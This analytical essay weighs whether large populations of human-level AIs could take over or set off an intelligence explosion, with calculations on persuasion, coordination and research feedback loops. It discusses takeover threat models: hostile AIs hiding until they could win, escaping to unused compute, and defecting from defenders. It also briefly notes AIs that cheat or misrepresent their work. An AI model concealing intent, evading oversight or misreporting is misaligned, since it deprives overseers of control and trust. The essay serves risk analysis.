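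The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions. AIs and people tried to change strangers' views on British policies in written conversations, and each stranger rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The AIs included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The people included 56 leading competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to spend about eight hours researching them. The AIs shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, an AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, on average, than canvassers did.

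The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They were still about four points behind. None of the 275 people in the policy debates analysed before the canvassers joined had an estimated effect above the AIs' average. The best humans are therefore probably not close to the limit of persuasion by text.

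The AIs' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they provided. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. AIs limited to human speed and length did no better than the coached debaters. A debater would have needed more than eight minutes to write as many words as an average AI reply. Six debaters together could write that many in about a minute and a half, but they would have to agree on what to say, and the researchers did not test teams.

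Quantity did replace skill here, but it was the quantity of words from one speaker rather than the number of speakers. Copies can also divide the work of persuasion well, because each can talk to a different person. But five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and in the charity experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. A group that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, and it might need to persuade particular officials who were suspicious of it or trusted somebody else more.

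Barak and Edelman had doubted that greater intelligence would help much with social manipulation, pointing out how hard it is to talk a child into giving up a toy. The experiments are good evidence against such broad scepticism, but they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Giving up part of a £1 bonus for a charity is a small sacrifice that many people are glad to make. Persuading a guard to disable a security system would be a much better test.

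AI has also advanced quickly at forecasting. A system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on a forecasting website, and an AI reportedly won one of the cups in 2026. These results cast doubt on the idea that people will stay ahead, but winning one tournament takes luck as well as skill. If 20 equally good entrants were ahead of everyone else and five of them were AIs, an AI would win a quarter of the time even if none was better than the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also concerned teams of trained people, so a fair test would compare AIs with a combined forecast from the best human forecasters over many geopolitical questions.

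These results also give reason to doubt that each worker would be only human-level. An AI that judges situations no better than a skilled person may still write far faster than anyone and bring far more facts to a conversation. Karnofsky's argument needs only human-level copies, but AI systems could become superhuman at many of the easily divided parts of strategy before they match the best people at choosing a plan. If their judgment then improved too, that could matter more than adding many more copies. In the earlier example, a judge with a correlation of 0.8 would make a better choice from a thousand plans than a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would make from a million.

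## How large an advantage a takeover would need

Someone can accept that shared mistakes, slow coordination and scarce resources would hold back a large group of AIs and still believe that the group could take over. The AIs would only need to be stronger than the people resisting them, which would not require brilliant strategy. Those people would also have to divide the work, wait for results and agree on plans.

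Writers on AI risk call a lead large enough for a takeover a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, defines it roughly as the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tried. One AI might have this advantage alone, or several might have it only if they coordinated. Holden Karnofsky's argument concerns the second case. No human-level AI has the advantage alone, so the group would lose it if too many of the AIs refused to take part.

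Nobody knows how capable AIs would have to be to take over. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists this as an open question. It also suggests that AIs that merely replace human workers could give their developer a large economic lead, which the developer might turn into lasting control. People would then be using the AIs against other people, but the capability they needed would still depend on how capable their opponents were.

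### People on another planet

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilization using only the internet. There are about as many of them as there are of us, and their population is growing rapidly. He thinks this should worry us, and that a large population of AIs without bodies should worry us for the same reason. The comparison is a good answer to the claims that only a superhuman mind could be dangerous and that AIs without bodies are harmless. But it also assumes that the attackers have a common purpose, computers that nobody on Earth can reach, and time to grow.

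A real planet of several billion people would probably contain rival countries, some of which might prefer to trade with us or warn us. Karnofsky assumes the AIs are united.

The AIs' computers would be much easier to reach than another planet. Karnofsky concedes that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, humans could drastically reduce the number of AIs by attacking or shutting down the few areas with most of the servers. The AIs would need a safe place to run, and he thinks a fairly modest amount of property could hold a huge population. With enough allies and destructive power, they might deter an attack, as many small countries do today. But the rough estimate earlier in this report, based on an AI mathematics test, was that each copy would cost $36,000 a year to run. At that rate, even a million copies would need $36 billion worth of computing a year, which would be hard to hide unless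 running a copy became much cheaper.

Growth takes time, but Karnofsky expects humans to drive most of it by running AIs for profit. Hostile AIs would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as a population avoids hopeless revolts. He therefore doubts that people would respond to warning signs in time.

How long the AIs would have to wait depends partly on the parallel exponent, λ. If their numbers doubled every six months and their opponents stayed the same, the AIs would double their relative output in a year with λ at 0.5, but would need two and a half years with λ at 0.2. In that time, people might discover them or build other AIs with different goals. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a simple model to show that a population of cooperating AIs could shrink if it started below a certain size and grow if it started above it, but doesn't claim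 that any current population is near that size.

Keeping the number of AIs small might not prevent a takeover. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because an AI that escaped could spread to all the computing power people had left unused. However, it would begin without any advantage in numbers, so its success would depend on whether it could grow unnoticed.

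*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, argues that this growth would take very little time. A company can copy a new model onto all its available computers as soon as the model is ready, and the page estimates that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. It also argues that AIs could use existing computers and machines, so they wouldn't need their own industry at first. But those instances were mostly serving separate customers, and an organisation needs more than many copies. The page itself puts little weight on comparing copies with individual people.

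### When both sides face diminishing returns

The power law makes it possible to work out how much a lead in numbers is worth. If A AIs face H people, and both sides have the same parallel exponent, the AIs' output relative to the humans' is

A^λ / H^λ = (A/H)^λ

If 300 million AIs faced a million people working full-time to stop them, the AIs would outnumber the people 300 to 1. With λ at 0.5, their lead in output would be √300, or about 17 to 1. With λ at 0.4, it would be about 10 to 1. Diminishing returns therefore shrink the advantage from greater numbers, but they would eliminate it only if both sides had reached a ceiling on output.

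| λ for both sides | Lead in output from 300 times as many workers | Lead in workers needed for 3 times the output | Lead in workers needed for 10 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 54 | 4.8 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 9.8 | 16 | 316 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 243 | 100,000 |

The last two columns matter because nobody knows how large a lead in output the AIs would need. If three times the defenders' output were enough, 300 million AIs would have it at every value of λ in the table. If they needed ten times the defenders' output, they would fall just short at λ = 0.4 and far short at λ = 0.2.

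The result also depends on who counts as a defender. There are about 17 people of working age for each of the 300 million AIs, but most of them would still have to grow food, treat patients and keep the electricity running. A million full-time defenders may be a reasonable guess for the first weeks of a conflict. If governments later raised that number to 100 million, the AIs' lead in workers would fall to 3 to 1, and their lead in output to 1.7 to 1 with λ at 0.5.

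The AIs' exponent might be higher than the defenders' if copies coordinate better than people, or lower if they duplicate each other's ideas and mistakes more. If the exponent for the million defenders stays at 0.5, they do the work of 1,000 people who lose nothing to crowding. Raising the exponent for the 300 million AIs from 0.5 to 0.6 would then increase their lead in output from 17 to 1 to about 122 to 1. Lowering it to 0.4 would cut their lead to 2.5 to 1, and at about 0.35 they would have no lead.

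A difference of 0.15 between the exponents is therefore enough to cancel a 300-fold lead in numbers. The estimates for human research alone range from about 0.2 to 0.6, and nobody has measured the exponent for either side of a conflict. The calculation shows that diminishing returns don't automatically protect humanity, but we can't use it to predict who would win.

Shared weaknesses could also harm the AIs suddenly. Suppose the defenders found a flaw that let them stop 90% of the copies. With λ at 0.5 for both sides, the remaining 30 million would still out-produce the defenders by about 5.5 to 1. But this assumes that the survivors could reorganise immediately. If the stopped copies had been coordinating the plans, the group might lose much more than two-thirds of its output.

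### What the defenders already have

Critics point out that humans begin with nearly all the chips, power stations and factories. As in the earlier example of scarce equipment, this advantage could outweigh even a 100-to-1 lead in effective labor, so a 17-to-1 lead might not be enough. Owning the equipment would matter less if AIs were already operating much of it when a conflict began, as Karnofsky thinks they might be.

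Humans also have institutions that combine the work of millions of people. The largest armies and companies each employ two million or more, with established chains of command and long experience of what goes wrong. Comparing AIs with individual people leaves out these organisations, which the AIs would have to contend with.

The AIs would have to build an organisation of their own. A manager given even a thousand new employees would have to decide what each should do, who should report to whom and which jobs had to come first. Nobody has ever run an organisation of 300 million workers, which would be more than a hundred times as large as most of the biggest employers. If the AIs could usefully organise only three million copies, they would outnumber a million defenders by 3 to 1 and produce about 1.7 times as much, with λ at 0.5.

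Managing huge numbers of AIs is a serious practical difficulty, but it may not last. Companies that want to sell the AIs' work have a strong incentive to learn how to manage them, and AIs could do much of the managing. By the time of a conflict, humans might already have solved the problem for their own purposes.

Proponents also reply that human institutions are slow and divided. Governments may take months to agree that a threat exists, and rivals may suspect each other of exaggerating it. A country might even protect hostile AIs in exchange for their help. If the million defenders were spread equally over 100 countries that shared nothing, each country would have 10,000 people working separately on the same problems. The AIs' lead over any one country would be 30,000 to 1 in workers and about 173 to 1 in output with λ at 0.5. Countries that shared what they learned could get much closer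 to the original 17 to 1, so cooperation between governments might help more than adding many more defenders.

### Whose side the other AIs would take

The defenders could use AIs too. Barak and Edelman expect people with AI tools to be able to compete with AIs that have long-term goals of their own, and the power law can be used to estimate how much those tools might help. If 10% of the 300 million AIs worked reliably for the defenders, 270 million AIs would face 30 million AIs and 1 million people. With λ at 0.5, the attackers' lead in output would fall from 17 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The lead would be about 1.5 to 1 if 30% of the AIs helped the defenders, and the two sides would be about equal if half did.

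Karnofsky considers the objection that a balance of power between many companies and governments would stop any one of them from bringing down civilization. He replies that this wouldn't help if AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. In his scenario, even the AIs people relied on for defence might join the attack. The defenders would probably want to use the best model available, which might be the same model that was attacking them. If 30 million AIs changed sides, the attackers' lead would return to 17 to 1, possibly in the middle of a crisis.

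This reply to the balance-of-power argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the AIs would be united, which is the point in dispute. AIs from different developers would be trained differently, and each developer would be watching its own systems for disloyalty. An AI trying to organise a revolt would also struggle to know whether another AI would join in or report it. The reply is much stronger if most of the world runs copies of one model, because the AIs on both sides would then share any flaw in its goals.

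AIs can be useful to the defenders without being completely trustworthy. The defenders could use independent tools to check software and proofs the AIs produce, though not their advice on strategy. People could also use an older, weaker model to look for suspicious behaviour in a newer one.

Relying on such checks could become riskier as AIs improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that the assurance from human oversight falls rapidly once AIs can misbehave in ways that people can't notice or understand. It also predicts that an intelligence explosion would give AIs far more total cognitive capability than humanity. This prediction goes beyond Karnofsky's argument because the AIs would be smarter than human level. But if AIs did nearly all the thinking on both sides, the number of human defenders would hardly matter, and the outcome would depend mainly on whether the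 defenders' AIs were loyal.

### Small forces that beat large states

In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo questions whether an attacker needs to be stronger than everyone else combined. His examples are from the early 16th century, when Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire. Each began with a small force and better technology, but Kokotajlo argues that the technology was far from overwhelming. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

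Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which an attacker defeats one rival at a time, offers people a leader to rally around, and gains allies for the next battle with each victory. For example, a newcomer with a strength of 1.2 might enter a region of eight states that each have a strength of 1. If it defeats them one at a time, gaining half the strength of each and losing none of its own, it ends with a strength of 5.2. An alliance of two states could have stopped it at the beginning.

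Historians dispute the idea that a few Spaniards brought down vast empires with stunning speed. Matthew Restall rejects it in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), an article by the archaeologist David Carballo, argues that the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, refuge and knowledge of the country.

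Kokotajlo's account allows for these allies, and the discussion of his talk gives their share of Cortés's army as 98%. At that proportion, 500 Spaniards would have been part of an army of 25,000. The case therefore shows how a small group can come to lead a large coalition, but gives little support to the idea that a small group can overpower a large one by itself.

Disease is another reason for caution about the comparison. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege, and epidemics also weakened the Incas. If a state that loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its strength, the conquerors still overcame an enormous disadvantage, but if it also loses its commanders and can no longer organise a defence, they may have faced something much weaker than an empire. Disease can't explain Afonso's success, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the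 same diseases as Europeans.

Afonso's conquests were also more limited, because he held ports and didn't rule the countries behind them. The political scientist Jason Sharman, in *Myths of military revolution*, finds that military innovation did little to explain European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. He attributes the expansion to local support and allies, and above all to Europeans' deference to powerful states outside Europe. On this account, the Portuguese succeeded partly because they didn't try to defeat every state they met.

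We also can't infer from three famous successes how often such attempts succeed. When a listener asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes. Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way.

The conquests show that a group can take over without first being stronger than all its potential opponents combined. This weakens any objection that assumes AIs must match the whole of humanity before they become dangerous. But the conquerors needed local allies, and the Tlaxcaltecs joined Cortés because they expected to gain from the Aztecs' defeat. AIs that were not much more capable than people might also need human allies, who could expose the plan or change sides.

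## Whether many AI researchers could build better ones

A population of human-level AIs that couldn't defeat humanity might still build AIs that could, which is Bostrom's point about indirect reach. On this view, the AIs only have to be good at AI research as a group, not at strategy. Research suits a large group better than strategy does because researchers can often test an idea within hours and keep it if it works. The AIs also wouldn't need to hide or fight anyone, since AI companies want this work done and would supply the chips.

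Diminishing returns to parallel labor affect research too, however. The reply succeeds only if AI researchers improve AI fast enough to outweigh them.

### The feedback loop

AI research can speed itself up even without more chips. If researchers find a way to run the same AI with half the computation, their company can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. If progress keeps accelerating this way, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

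Charles Jones's growth equation shows when that would happen. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β) · N^λ, and the number of AI researchers N now rises in proportion to A, so

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, a condition that economists usually write as r > 1, where

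r = λ / β

This r measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

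A severe penalty for parallel work doesn't rule out an explosion, because β may also be small. If λ is only 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is 2.

Economists can also estimate r without knowing λ. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Human researchers were already getting in each other's way during those years, so the estimate already reflects the progress lost to crowding. An objector therefore can't subtract a further penalty for crowding unless copies crowd each other more than people did.

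However, λ does affect how quickly progress would accelerate. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.6, progress becomes ten times as fast after software efficiency has doubled about 33 times, a ten-billion-fold improvement. With λ at 0.2, it takes about 100 doublings, a 10^30-fold improvement. Software would probably reach its limits long before that, so a low λ could make the acceleration too gradual to matter.

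### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level has halved about every 8 months, and the cost of running one has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware has become cheaper. Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

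Other kinds of software have improved at very different rates. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and, over a short period, every 25 days in the video game Dota. Nearly half of the algorithm families in a broader survey had barely improved in decades.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, compares several estimates of r. The first two in the table come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and the one for chess comes from Ege Erdil and colleagues. Of the last two, one is by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and the other is Tadepalli's own.

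| Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, adjusted by Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1.

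In Forethought's study of how quick and big an intelligence explosion would be, Davidson and Houlden started their estimate at 1.4, based on data from computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AIs more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger and larger hardware to exploit. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because returns probably get worse over time.

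Most of these steps are educated guesses, and the final r depends heavily on the doubling for capability. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If the other steps stay in proportion, r would be about 1.0 with the lower factor and about 1.5 with the higher one. Without any adjustment for capability, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down.

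This adjustment reflects how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Someone who thinks that more researchers are a poor substitute for better ones should use a higher factor, which makes an explosion more likely. The strongest argument against a powerful collective therefore also supports the feedback loop.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported growth assumptions. He concludes that the leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers in 2010 and Bostrom in 2014, do not overcome the reasons for scepticism. The estimates of r are the best available answer to this objection, because they replace an assumption about growth with a measured ratio. But they cover only a few kinds of software, most are close to 1, and they come from a period when the researchers were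 human and hardware kept improving.

Sceptics sometimes also compare adding AI researchers to giving one model more computing power, which raises its accuracy by smaller and smaller amounts. Defenders answer that the added researchers would work on many different problems rather than answer one more accurately. That is a good answer as long as the research divides into different problems.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Davidson. Much of this literature shares contributors and data, so the general agreement among these papers is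 weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### A jump or an explosion

Davidson and Houlden also simulated the period after full automation, again with 30 AIs for every human researcher and each AI working 30 times as fast as a human. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Roughly three years passed between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden expect that compressing 30 years of progress into one would take a completely new approach to AI or an implausibly large gain in efficiency.

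In the median case, most of this comes from the initial jump in research labor rather than the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden assume automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They also assume software has recently accounted for half of AI progress. Software progress at eight times its old pace would therefore deliver about four years' worth of AI progress in a year, even if it never accelerated further.

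They also expect r to fall steadily as software approaches its limits, which in the median case are 11 orders of magnitude away. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of that distance. If we use their median exponent of 0.3 for parallel labor and treat each doubling of efficiency as one doubling of software, progress would peak at a rate only about 14% faster than just after the jump. Their median case is a large step up in speed followed by a slow decline. A runaway process requires a higher r or more distant limits.

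This makes parallel labor more important than the condition r > 1 suggests. Suppose a company's 900-fold increase in labor came entirely from copies thinking at human speed. With λ at 0.6, the exponent would be 0.3 and software progress would become about 7.7 times as fast. With λ at 0.2, the exponent would be 0.1 and software progress would become only about twice as fast. AI progress as a whole would then be no faster than it is today, because the hardware would have stopped improving. A low λ may therefore leave r above 1 and still prevent the jump in speed that the forecast mostly depends on.

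### More researchers or better ones

The standard model may not describe an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that when A stands for efficiency, the loop produces more AI labor rather than smarter AIs, which he calls a labor explosion. Someone who doubts collective superintelligence could fully accept this account, since a labor explosion only provides more of the human-level copies whose usefulness is in dispute.

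Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also use their research to make themselves more intelligent. For example, they could use the compute freed by more efficient training to train a larger model. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective training compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) might yield 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If that is roughly right, the same research that multiplies the copies also improves each one. But the estimate is informal and extrapolates far beyond any existing system.

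Tadepalli tries to separate quantity from quality. He notes that in the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his own model, an explosion requires AI to improve quickly enough in two ways:

- Efficiency is the amount of research that AI does with each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. If only this improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything back.
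- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only this improves, the same amount of AI labor gets spread over more tasks.

He estimates that the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power grows about 2.5 times a year, while the number of researchers grows about 2.4 times. This gives the r of 1.07 for efficiency in the table.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If 100 hours of human work remained, one doubling would leave 40 hours and the next would leave 16. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power. The resulting figure, which must also exceed 1,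 is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. In this model, the supply of AI labor is more likely to run short than AI's ability, which counts against the view that a lack of ability will be the main obstacle.

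But the model measures a task's difficulty by its length, and some of the hardest steps in research are short. Deciding which of ten projects to pursue may take an hour, and a poor choice can waste a year. Tadepalli also acknowledges that in his model, quantity can still replace quality within a single task. If no number of ordinary researchers could choose the project well, the problem with the first-year students also arises within a single task.

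Better AI researchers wouldn't necessarily be better strategists either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper led by Tom Cunningham of METR, distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that are useful throughout the economy. AIs might train their successors mainly on tasks that a computer can grade quickly, and so produce superb programmers but mediocre negotiators. Research skill may carry over to strategy, but proponents have to argue for that separately.

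### Help from other industries

Software is only one of the feedback loops that could speed up AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of industries in which advances in one help researchers in others. Higher output also pays for more research, which adds an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

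Two feedback loops can therefore accelerate progress together even if neither could alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' mathematics, the strength of a loop is the product of its links, and the strengths of separate loops add up. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. Suppose that doubling software efficiency, through its effects on software research alone, multiplies the amount of improvement per month by 2^0.9. This loop has a strength of 0.9, which is just too weak. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in software leads to 0.5% better chips, and that 1% better chips speed up software research by 0.4%. This second loop adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which brings the total to 1.1, so progress accelerates.

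In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and only 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's growth becomes infinite. But feedback loops through hardware are slow because better chip designs take years of manufacturing and construction to have an effect. The simulation is also more a demonstration of the mechanism than a forecast.

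### The length of each round

Ord argues that most models neglect the time it takes to go around the loop once, which he calls the generation time. These models treat improvement as continuous, but an AI can't help design its successor's successor until somebody has built the successor. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In an early example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before because the machines are faster, so the total time never exceeds four years.

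No real process can keep shortening its rounds like this. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation took three months, there would be four a year, however many researchers worked on them.

Progress could still be extremely fast if each generation brought a large enough gain. Suppose each new system's ability equals its predecessor's ability plus the square of that ability. Starting from 1, four rounds in a year would raise ability to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. Sequential steps limit the number of rounds but not the gain from each one. This weakens the comparison with a fixed project, where a long critical path limits how quickly the work can be finished.

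AIs might also shorten the rounds. They could improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one from scratch, as Chan and colleagues suggest, or train a new model more efficiently so that it reaches the same level sooner. Ord expects the rounds to reach some minimum length, so he thinks very rapid growth without a singularity is more likely than the standard equations imply.

### Trammell's three cases

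Phil Trammell adds a condition that these models leave out, a ceiling (P) on the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If this ceiling seldom mattered in the past, as he thinks, the historical r shows how progress responds to additional researchers below the ceiling, but not how quickly the ceiling rises.

Trammell distinguishes three cases, assuming that software has historically grown faster than research effort:

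- If P grows at least as fast as research effort, the ceiling makes no difference and progress accelerates as in the standard model.
- If P grows more slowly than research effort, but still fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research, progress accelerates less sharply.
- If P grows only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

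If software has historically grown more slowly than research effort, there is no explosion in his model whatever happens to P.

Extending the earlier example slightly shows how much the cases differ. Suppose P doubles φ times whenever software efficiency doubles, and the ceiling applies from the start. Progress then accelerates only if φ × r is above 1. In the table, λ = 0.6, r = 1.2, and the first doubling takes three months.

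| φ | Time for each further doubling | Time until software is a million times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% shorter than the last | 2.8 years |
| 0.9 | 3% shorter | 3.9 years |
| 0.83 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 15% longer | 25 years |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases. They lead to very different long-run futures, but they reach a millionfold increase in software efficiency within about two years of each other. Showing that progress won't accelerate therefore doesn't defeat the claim, since steady but very fast progress could still produce much better AIs within a few years. The objection is much stronger if P rises so slowly that progress slows down, as in the last row.

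A low starting value of P would also strengthen the objection. If few AIs could work together usefully at first and the first doubling took two years instead of three months, every figure in the last column would be eight times as large, and even the fastest case would take about 22 years.

AIs could also research coordination, and so raise P themselves. Cursor's swarms improved quickly, but the early ones were so badly organised that large improvements were easy to find. Trammell notes that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, which a larger workforce can't solve arbitrarily fast.

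Trammell's bound limits how many researchers a project can use, but not how good they are. He lists several ways that automation could speed up research without adding researchers. These include the loyalty and potential variety of AI researchers, and the possibility that each AI could become more intelligent and develop better research taste, meaning judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, much faster than people can. If a project could use only 1,000 researchers, replacing them with 1,000 better ones would still speed it up. The bound is therefore a serious obstacle to a loop that relies on adding more copies, but less of an obstacle if the loop makes each copy better.

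### What AI companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

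Outsiders can't check the second figure. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided this work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it, but published only the totals. Anthropic also sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its products can do difficult work.

Even if the figure is accurate, research may not have become much faster. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. It would be twice as fast if AI did half the work, and ten times as fast if AI did 90%.

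People can therefore read the same trend in opposite ways. A proponent can point out that the share of work done by AI rose from almost nothing in about half a year, and that each further increase is worth more than the last. An objector can reply that AI may have taken over the easiest work first, and that studies of programmers have found much larger increases in code than in finished software. Both sides agree that AI is doing more of the work. To settle the disagreement, researchers would still need to measure how much faster AI is improving as a result.

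The evidence on the quality of AI research is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AIs have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research, and that in some situations they are better at predicting which research ideas will succeed. One automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and current AIs sometimes cheat or misrepresent what they have done. A large group of AIs that did this would have to spend some of its labor checking its own results.

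Cunningham and colleagues come closer to measuring the feedback loop. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI's scores on many benchmarks, and ask how much each point raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual effect since the arrival of coding agents is about 9%, based on what AI engineers say about how much the tools help them. A ten-point gain would multiply productivity by about 2.4 at 9% per point, and by about four at 15%.

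On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe the estimate as a rough calculation, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. They find evidence that the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Such an acceleration is less likely if computing power becomes harder to supply, because past improvements in algorithms depended on ever more of it.

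AI companies could reduce this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The efficiency data would be especially valuable because, in Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all his other inputs combined.

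### An experiment that could favour either side

None of these figures shows how many AI researchers can usefully work on one problem. Trammell's proposed experiment would measure this directly by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents.

Suppose groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents each had a week to make the small language model NanoGPT train faster, and researchers counted how many times each group halved the training time. If every tenfold increase in agents multiplied the number of halvings by four, λ would be about 0.6, with no sign of a ceiling. If going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 raised the number by only 10%, the ceiling would be close to 1,000 agents.

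Agents need chips for their experiments, so a shortage of chips could be mistaken for crowding. To tell them apart, researchers would have to run one version in which the number of chips increases with the number of agents and another in which it stays fixed. Larger groups would also get further in a week and run into harder ideas, which would make the estimate of λ too low. Researchers could reduce that problem by comparing how soon each group reaches the same early target.

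Repeating the tests with newer models and tools could also show whether the ceiling rises fast enough. With r at 1.2, the ceiling has to double at least 0.83 times for every doubling of software efficiency. If software became 16 times as efficient, a rise in the ceiling from 1,000 agents to more than 10,000 would favour the reply. If the ceiling rose only to 2,000, the growing number of AI researchers would soon exceed the number that could usefully work together.

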